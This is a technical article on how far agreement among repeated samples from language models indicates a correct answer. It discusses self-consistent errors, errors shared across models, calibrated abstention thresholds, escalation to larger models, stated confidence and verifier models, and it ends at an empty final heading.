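Agreement between samples is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the model's errors vary from sample to sample. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that is unsure should give varied answers, while one that has learned the answer should keep giving it. But all the samples come from the same parameters and prompt, so a misconception from training or a misleading prompt can produce the same mistake in every one.

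Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 95% of the time, and on 15 it gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time. On the other 25 its answers vary, and it gives the right one 30% of the time. A single sample is right about 65% of the time. Now suppose a user draws ten samples per question and keeps only the unanimous answers. An answer with a 95% chance comes up ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the user keeps about 36 of the 60 right answers and 9 of the 15 wrong ones. Almost none of the other 25 questions get a unanimous answer, so about 80% of the answers the user keeps are right.

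Agreement helps here by filtering out the scattered answers, but further sampling can't raise accuracy above 80%. With 100 samples and a threshold of 90% agreement, nearly all of the 60 questions and the 15 misconceptions pass, so accuracy stays at about 80% (60 out of 75).

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, express this limit as an inequality. Let C be a confidence score based on agreement and S the true probability that another sample would give the same answer. Averaged over the answers with the score C,

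|accuracy − C| ≤ |S − C| + |accuracy − S|

Drawing more samples reduces the first term on the right, which is the error in measuring agreement. It does not change the second term, because that term is the gap between how often the model repeats its answers and how often those answers are right.

### Where agreement detects errors well

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

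Their tests counted errors of every kind, and semantic entropy still did well. Its average AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one) stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' internal states averaged only 0.69, although it could in principle detect consistent errors too. The researchers inferred that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error at the time. The sentence-length tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, so this inference may not hold for current models.

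Later results on newer open-weight models are similar or better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy scored between 0.75 and 0.88. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3, agreement among eight samples scored 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other tests. Zollo and colleagues compared single answers from nine reasoning models with 100 further samples per question. Across 36 combinations of model and test, answers that the model repeated more often were right more often. These results are good evidence that agreement is a useful predictor of correctness for small open-weight models on trivia, school science and mathematics.

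A score with a good AUROC can still leave too many errors among the answers it rates safest. Using entropy alone, Phillips and colleagues couldn't get the error rate among accepted answers from Ministral 8B on biomedical questions down to 15% without rejecting nearly everything. Entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both score near zero, so rejecting higher-entropy answers can't bring the error rate below that of the near-zero group. The 20% error rate in the example above is the same kind of limit.

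### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs in meaning. They measured how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TriviaQA.

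| Model | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, or worse. This follows largely from their definition, since errors on which 15 samples agree nearly always have low entropy. A correct answer that varies even slightly across samples then has higher entropy than the error and is rated more likely to be wrong, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

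More tellingly, methods that don't count agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the score for a method based on token probabilities fell from 0.82 on inconsistent errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.63 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Self-consistent errors look more like correct answers than inconsistent errors do by all three measures.

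Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Agreement therefore detects a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, agreement can flag at most three quarters of them. If a large model makes 5 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, it can flag at most a third. The counts depend on the temperature, because some sets of answers that are unanimous at 0.5 would not be unanimous at 1.

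### High agreement on hard questions

Ding's data come from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each compared two set-ups using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Together they produced 5,300 sets of 50 samples, or 265,000 in total, on 394 questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science with four answer choices) and AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers).

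The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 over twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. Zero would mean no relation. The relation is stronger than these figures suggest, because a score with many levels can't correlate perfectly with an outcome that is only right or wrong. If p is the share of majority answers that are right and no agreement scores are tied, the highest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.87 when half are right. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, where 17% were right, the maximum is 0.65, and the actual correlation was 0.31.

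The table gives the GPQA results. The last column follows from the three before it.

| Model | Correlation | All majorities wrong | Sets with 80% agreement or more | Wrong in those sets | Wrong in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.35 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 0.38 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

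A user who accepted only GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would have discarded 23% of its answers and cut the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The same rule would have cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning from 42% to 28%. GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement than mini on the same questions, 89% against 82%, but wasn't more accurate. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got high agreement and mostly wrong samples.

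The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions and one prompt on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini, 89% against 82%, though both were right 48% of the time. The correlation between agreement and correctness was only slightly lower for GPT-4.1, 0.35 against 0.41, and the difference could be chance. GPT-4.1's higher agreement is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that agreement is a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

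Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or wrongly marked, so a few of the confident errors may be right answers. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, so the 48% isn't an estimate for current models.

Ding ran a smaller test on newer Anthropic models, drawing ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.29 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Their high-agreement answers were wrong 43%, 20% and 36% of the time, respectively. Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but its majority answer was right on 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a difference of about two questions. The 95% interval for Sonnet's correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.90. These results are too imprecise to rank the three models reliably, but they show that agreement can be a strong signal even on GPQA.

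### Agreement on a letter instead of an answer

With multiple-choice questions, samples can agree because the model favours a position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. If agreement depended only on the content of the options, the majority would choose the same answer in every order. It did so on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time whatever it contained, compared with about 25% for a model with no position preference.

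Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but 48 questions are too few to measure these drops precisely. Samples drawn with the options in a single order can't reveal the problem, because each option has the same position in every sample.

### Why wrong samples agree

Independent samples can agree on a mistake simply because the model strongly prefers it. To find out how much of the agreement this explains, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data. For each set of 50 samples with a wrong majority, they did the following:

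1. They used the other sets for the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
2. They simulated sets of 50 independent votes with those probabilities.
3. They kept the simulated sets with a wrong majority and divided their average agreement by that of the real sets.

A ratio of 1 means a fixed preference and independent draws account for all the agreement. The ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. When the simulation instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, the ratio was only 0.34 to 0.55, so the model's mistakes on a question cluster on particular wrong answers.

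Differences between the participants' prompts could explain the remaining gap on AIME. If one person's prompt leads mostly to the answer 12 and another's mostly to 20, the answers within each set agree strongly, but the estimate from the other sets makes the model look divided. When the researchers let the preference vary from set to set, the simulated agreement on AIME exceeded the real agreement. They also ran five open-weight models with one fixed procedure, and the ratio was close to 1 in all ten combinations of model and test. That fits the explanation but can't prove it, because the models changed along with the procedure.

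These results fit Bay and Yearick's evidence that repeated samples behave like independent draws. The cause of the preference for a wrong answer is still unknown.

### Consistent errors in newer models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They repeated the questions and also changed each one in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, rewording, translating or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each change. They compared the answers to the three versions with the answer to the original, and counted a set of answers as consistent if it scored at least 0.8, where 1 means that all the answers match.

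| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers made up 90% of all answers and 60% of all errors, a figure the paper stresses. A group that large would contain most of the errors unless agreement predicted correctness extremely well. Keeping only the consistent answers lowers the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave an identical wrong answer to every version of the question, so rephrasing it would not have exposed them.

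The researchers also argue that the pattern is robust because it hardly changes with the threshold, but their scoring formula makes this almost inevitable. Four answers to a multiple-choice question score 1 if all match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible score in between, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects nearly the same sets. The 23,170 sets also come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less precise than they would be if the sets were independent.

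### Harmful errors in radiology

Agreement would be more useful if the most harmful mistakes were also the least consistent. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using 34 open-weight models and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or mismanagement. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how stable it was under repeated sampling.

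Without reference material, the models' average score was 94.9 for right answers, 86.8 for wrong answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. High-risk errors were thus about as stable as other errors. They made up 12% of all answers, and about two thirds of these errors had a score of at least 80. Wrong answers from more accurate models were, if anything, more stable than those from less accurate models.

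Wind and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidence isn't a reliable safety signal. The scores support that conclusion for a simple cutoff such as 80. They are weaker evidence that agreement can't rank answers at all, because most right answers score close to 100, and a seven-point gap between the averages could still help identify the riskiest cases.

In eight of the models, a majority vote, usually over 20 samples, changed accuracy and the rate of high-risk errors by less than a percentage point. Giving the models a short clinical explanation that supported the right answer cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The explanation came from people who already knew the answer, so this result is a best case for reference material, and a hospital couldn't use the same method.

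### When different companies' models agree

Agreement between models from different companies is probably stronger evidence of correctness than agreement within one model, because their parameters differ, but these models still share many mistakes. On 46 of the GPQA questions, Ding compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of the three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%. Given how often each model chose each option, they would match 38% of the time by chance. The rate for Haiku 4.5 was 67%, against 31% by chance. For Opus 4.7 it was 50%, against 27% by chance, but on only 12 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

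Larger comparisons also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

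Tan and colleagues found far less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The difference is partly because Tan and colleagues divide by all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, whereas Ding divides only by the questions both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions with open answers, which gave the models more ways to differ.

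The probability that two models are both wrong about a claim depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both accept a given false claim. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that chance to 3.7%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the formula behind these figures in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study 15 open-weight models judging the same claims. Up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, depending on the pair and the test.

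Choosing models from different families helped less than expected. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal states, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy matters at least as much as their independence.

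### When agreement is informative

Question difficulty accounts for much of the contrast between the financial and the science results. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and restricting attention to high-agreement answers multiplies them by a fixed ratio:

odds with high agreement = odds overall × (share of right answers with high agreement ÷ share of wrong answers with high agreement)

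The table applies this to three of the results above, counting the consistent answers in the financial study as high agreement.

| Model and test | Right overall | Right answers with high agreement | Wrong answers with high agreement | Ratio | Right when agreement is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 93% | 60% | 1.5 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 58% | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 72% |
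| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 52% |

Agreement was most informative for GPT-4.1 mini, but its high-agreement answers were much less reliable than those in the financial study because it got far more questions wrong overall. If the models in the financial study got only half of their questions right and their ratio stayed at 1.5, about 40% of their high-agreement answers would be wrong. An error rate measured on easy questions therefore doesn't predict the error rate on hard ones, even for the same model and threshold.

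The answer format matters because a guess can be right by luck. Althoubi calculates the resulting limit on AUROC. Suppose a model with accuracy a either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, with a chance c of being right. It then knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. A perfect score ranks the known answers above every wrong one, but can only tie the lucky guesses with the wrong answers, so

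highest AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA, where the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 25%. By this calculation, it got only 18% of the questions right without guessing, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is then 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but less poor than the same score would be on a test with open answers.

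For every model and prompt, Ding's correlations were higher on AIME, which has open answers that rarely match by luck, than on multiple-choice GPQA. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the format may not be the only cause. Errors can also be consistent on open-answer questions. In the financial study, 83% of the errors on open-answer calculation questions were consistent, compared with 48% on the easiest multiple-choice exam.

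Agreement becomes less useful as a model's answers become more concentrated. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA sets, so that threshold flagged only 23% as doubtful. Users can check for this without knowing the right answers by counting how many of their questions get nearly unanimous samples. If almost all do, agreement can flag only the few that remain.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers cluster even more, and Althoubi found that it also made agreement slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the four tests other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The drop didn't appear on every test. Reasoning also made both models right more often, so a high-agreement answer could still be more trustworthy with reasoning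 on, despite the lower AUROC.

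## Turning agreement into a decision and adding other evidence

The error rate among high-agreement answers varies so much between models and tests that users have to measure it on their own questions. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough for a first estimate. If agreement alone leaves too many errors, users can catch some of them with a second kind of evidence, especially if it doesn't come from the same model.

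### Setting a threshold from questions with known answers

1. Collect questions from the intended use, with reliable answers.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, decoding settings and number of samples.
3. Sample every question, and record the agreement and whether the most common answer is right.
4. Count the errors at each level of agreement.
5. Choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate, allowing for chance.

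In this invented record, a model answered 300 questions ten times each.

| Matching samples | Questions | Wrong | Error rate at this level | Error rate at this level or above | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| 8 or 9 | 70 | 14 | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 6 or 7 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| 5 or fewer | 40 | 28 | 70% | 21% | not a candidate |

The last column follows the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026). If x of n accepted answers are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability γ. Trying more thresholds raises the risk that at least one bound falls below the true error rate, so a user who accepts a 5% risk of a false guarantee and tries three thresholds sets γ to 5%/3, or about 1.7%.

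If the user can tolerate a 15% error rate, the threshold is eight matching samples, and the system answers 73% of the questions. With a limit of 5%, no threshold passes and the method marks the limit as unattainable, even though only 4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Supporting a 5% limit would take 80 accepted answers, even if none of them were wrong.

The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones and the model and decoding settings stay the same. The candidate thresholds must also be fixed before anyone looks at the results. The pseudocode in Dong and Shinnou's paper tries every observed score as a threshold without dividing the risk among them, so code copied from it would not have the guarantee the paper proves.

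The bound covers the accepted answers as a group. In the example, answers with eight or more matches have an overall error rate of 9%, but the rate is 4% for unanimous answers and 20% for much weaker ones. If the costs are known, it is better to decide separately for each level of agreement. Suppose an error costs $50 and a $5 human check always finds it. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the user accepts unanimous answers and checks the rest. If no check is available, the system should abstain wherever a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

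A threshold that looks sensible can be far too low when applied to a model's raw probabilities. Tomov and colleagues tested a rule for answering or abstaining with a nominal cutoff of 0.25. After they corrected the models' probabilities using labelled questions, the rule gave an answer only when the raw probability, estimated from 20 samples, was above about 0.7.

### How much high agreement should change an estimate

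The same kind of record gives a likelihood ratio, the figure that multiplied the odds in the earlier comparison of finance and science questions. In Ding's results for GPT-4.1 mini without written reasoning, 62% of sets reached 80% agreement, 36% of those had a wrong majority, and 52% of all majorities were right. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sets with high agreement and a right answer make up 0.62 × 0.64 = 39.7% of the total, and those with high agreement and a wrong answer make up 0.62 × 0.36 = 22.3%.
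2. High agreement therefore occurs for 39.7/52 = 76.3% of right answers and 22.3/48 = 46.5% of wrong ones. The ratio is 1.64.
3. The odds of being right start at 52/48 = 1.08. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.78, which is a probability of 64%.

For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.17, so high agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 48% to only 52%.

On these questions, agreement was more useful for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones with both models. Low agreement lowered the chance of an answer being right from 52% to 32% for mini and from 48% to 35% for GPT-4.1.

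The 64% also follows directly from the 36% error rate. The ratio gives a rough estimate for easier or harder questions, but the ratio may differ for those questions, so the estimate is only a stopgap until the user has labelled some of their own questions.

### Stopping early when samples agree

Adaptive sampling draws answers one at a time and stops once the leading answer is clear. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common stopping rule that uses only the vote counts of the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂. The rule gives the leader's true share of those votes a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution and stops sampling when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a set threshold.

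At a 95% threshold, sampling can stop after four matching answers (96.9%) but not after three (93.8%). If one answer disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes, because 5–1 gives 93.8% and 6–1 gives 96.5%. A simpler rule in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree.

Ding simulated early stopping on his stored samples. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, a saving of 60%. The majority answer was still wrong 60% of the time, the same as with all 50 samples, so early stopping did not make the vote trustworthy. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the saving was 82%. In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use token probabilities and accept some answers after a single sample. With a small Gemma model, they reduced the computation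 for voting on school arithmetic by up to 70% without losing accuracy.

Early stopping inflates the agreement score because it tends to stop when one answer happens to be ahead. If a model splits evenly between two answers, its first four samples match 12.5% of the time, and stopping there makes the answers look unanimous. A threshold set with ten samples per question therefore doesn't apply to adaptive sampling, which needs its own labelled record.

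### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

Many systems send low-agreement questions to a more capable model, which is called escalation. This works only if the second model fixes more answers than it spoils. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives the change in accuracy as

change = share escalated × ( e × r − (1 − e) × h )

Here e is the share of escalated answers that are wrong, r is the share of those wrong answers that the larger model corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the escalated answers are wrong, and the larger model corrects 30% of them but changes 20% of the right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy on the escalated questions then rises by 0.18 − 0.08, or 10 points. If the larger model corrects only 10% of the wrong answers, accuracy falls by 2 points, even though agreement identified the errors equally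 well in both cases.

In Ding's simulation, escalating by agreement scored 36% at best. Always using GPT-4.1 mini scored 40%, and always using GPT-4.1, the most expensive model, scored 33%. Escalation failed there because it sent the hardest questions to a model that was no better at them.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, had more success with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school arithmetic problems. The spread of ten samples from the small model predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but the AUROC was only 0.734 for predicting which questions the large model would fix. A system that sent the most doubtful 56% of questions to the large model scored 52.8%, compared with 37.2% for the small model alone and 48.4% for the large model alone. Both models scored low for such an easy test, perhaps because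 a limit of 256 tokens cut off some solutions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

That accuracy was expensive. If a router draws k samples from the small model, escalates a share r of the questions, and the large model costs γ times as much per answer, the router is cheaper than always using the large model only when

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples per question and 56% of questions escalated, the large model would have to cost about 23 times as much as the small one for routing to break even. Pishehvar and colleagues put the ratio at 12, based on model size, so routing cost 39% more than sending every question to the large model. With five samples, routing cost slightly less than using the large model alone and was at least as accurate.

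Escalation also can't correct errors that both models make. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested a model that grades other models' answers, the stronger fallback model, GPT-6, repeated 15 of the first judge's 75 errors. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that the first model's confidence must also vary enough to identify the hard cases. One small Gemini model had the most to gain from escalation, but its confidence was nearly constant, so the system couldn't use it to choose which cases to escalate.

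A trial of escalation needs enough initial errors to show a benefit. Even if every change is an improvement, a standard two-sided paired test needs at least six changes to give a significant result, because six changes in the same direction would occur by chance 3% of the time, and five would occur 6% of the time. In one of Sethi's comparisons, the first answers contained only four errors that escalation could have corrected, so even a perfect method couldn't have produced a significant result.

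### Reordering options and rewording the question

Extra evidence is most valuable when it can reveal an error that a model repeats in every sample. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for such an error. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between samples requires no additional samples, but the user has to count votes by each option's content, not its letter.

For other questions, Sethi's procedure is to generate a greedy answer, run three reworded versions of the question at temperature 0, and record the share of new answers that match the first. The safer rewordings change only the instructions, such as the requested output format. Replacing words with synonyms or cutting earlier context can change the task, in which case a different answer doesn't indicate an error.

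With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, this score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But replacing low-scoring answers with a new random sample changed no outcomes, and the procedure took more than four times as many calls as a single answer. In a second test, with a DeepSeek model and 60 arithmetic problems, no score was low enough to trigger a replacement. Rewording can therefore identify answers to check, but drawing another sample from the same model is a poor way to check them. Rewording also fails to detect misconceptions that persist when the question is reworded, which made up most of the consistent errors in the financial study.

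### Asking the model how confident it is

A prompt can ask for a probability along with the answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for both on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

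Newer models also vary in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models questions about invented financial documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, its stated confidence was at least 90 for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. No threshold below 90 could have filtered out any of its errors. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same confidence range averaged 94.5, and 95% were right. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so these figures may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence.

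Stated confidence can be much less accurate on unusual tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Selecting problems by a high estimate favours overestimates, so the gap would probably be smaller for randomly chosen problems. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age, and for five of them, higher stated confidence did not go with more correct answers.

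P(True) is a related measure that needs access to token probabilities. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Ding compared P(True) with agreement and stated confidence, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. The rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance.

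The probability the model gives to the tokens in its answer can be used as evidence without asking it another question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this measure with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and found an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.750 for agreement among ten samples. It works best for short answers with one standard wording. In Pishehvar and colleagues' arithmetic test, it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.647.

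### Comparing confidence across invented alternatives

A model can give high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCO, uses this contradiction to lower the confidence score:

1. The model answers the question and produces several alternative answers.
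2. In separate prompts, it gives a confidence for each one.
3. A small language model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer.
4. The program divides the main answer's confidence by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
5. It averages the result with the share of ordinary samples that match the answer.

With only the two birth years, the total is 1.2, so the confidence in 1980 falls from 60% to 50%. If three of five samples also gave 1980, the final score would be 55%.

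For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, DINCO with five alternatives and five samples had an AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.097. Agreement among ten samples scored 0.785 and 0.236, and even with 100 samples it still did worse than DINCO. DINCO took 32% more computation than the ten samples.

DINCO's advantage depends on access to token probabilities. With text alone, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA was 0.605, well below the 0.750 for agreement, although its calibration was better. Agreement is therefore still the better way to rank answers when a commercial model returns only text. DINCO also fails to flag a wrong answer if the model has high confidence in it and low confidence in every alternative, because the score then stays high.

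### Using a second model

A second model can judge an answer without writing one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the question and the first model's answer to a verifier and measure how improbable it finds the answer's tokens:

surprise = exp( −average of ln p ), over the tokens of the answer

If the verifier gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, the surprise is 5.2, while an answer whose tokens all had probability 1 would score 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The gain was smaller on arithmetic, and on trivia the first model's own probabilities did better for some pairs of models. The method needs only one pass through an open-weight verifier, so it takes much less compute than sampling.

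The cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues targets self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that appear in every sample. It also gives the question and answer to a verifier, but reads the verifier's internal state at the last token. A small classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns that state into an error score, s₂. A similar classifier on the answering model gives s₁, and the final score is

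(1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

with the weight λ chosen on separate labelled questions. The table shows how well different signals separated self-consistent errors from right answers, over four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the answering model | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifiers on both models | 0.81–0.93 |

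Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. When the researchers trained the classifiers on one question set and tested them on the other, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. This is good evidence that a second model contains information about these errors that more samples from the first can't provide.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the verifier. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier on the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. The verifier needs only the answer's text, so the approach should also work for commercial models whose internal states are hidden, although Tan and colleagues tested only open-weight ones.

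Both methods miss errors that the two models share. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these without labels by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%. It misses the other four errors because at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers in each of those pairs.

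### Running code and consulting sources

External checks can catch even errors that every model makes, because the evidence doesn't come from a model's memory. For a calculation, the model can solve the problem once in words and once as a program that a computer runs. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* treats a match between the two answers as a very strong signal and stops sampling early when it occurs. Running the program removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still misread the question the same way in both solutions. Tests can check code, but they catch only the faults they cover.

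Checking a factual answer involves splitting it into claims, finding the passage that supports each one, and having a person or program confirm the support. Sánchez distinguishes this from a citation, which a model can attach to a claim that the source doesn't support. Claims need checking even when the model has been given the right documents. The six models in his study were wrong on 11% to 17% of questions with only the relevant documents available, and on 20% to 33% with irrelevant documents added, though the grader's mistakes inflate these figures somewhat. This check still misses errors in the source itself and relevant passages that nobody found.

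### Combining agreement with a second check

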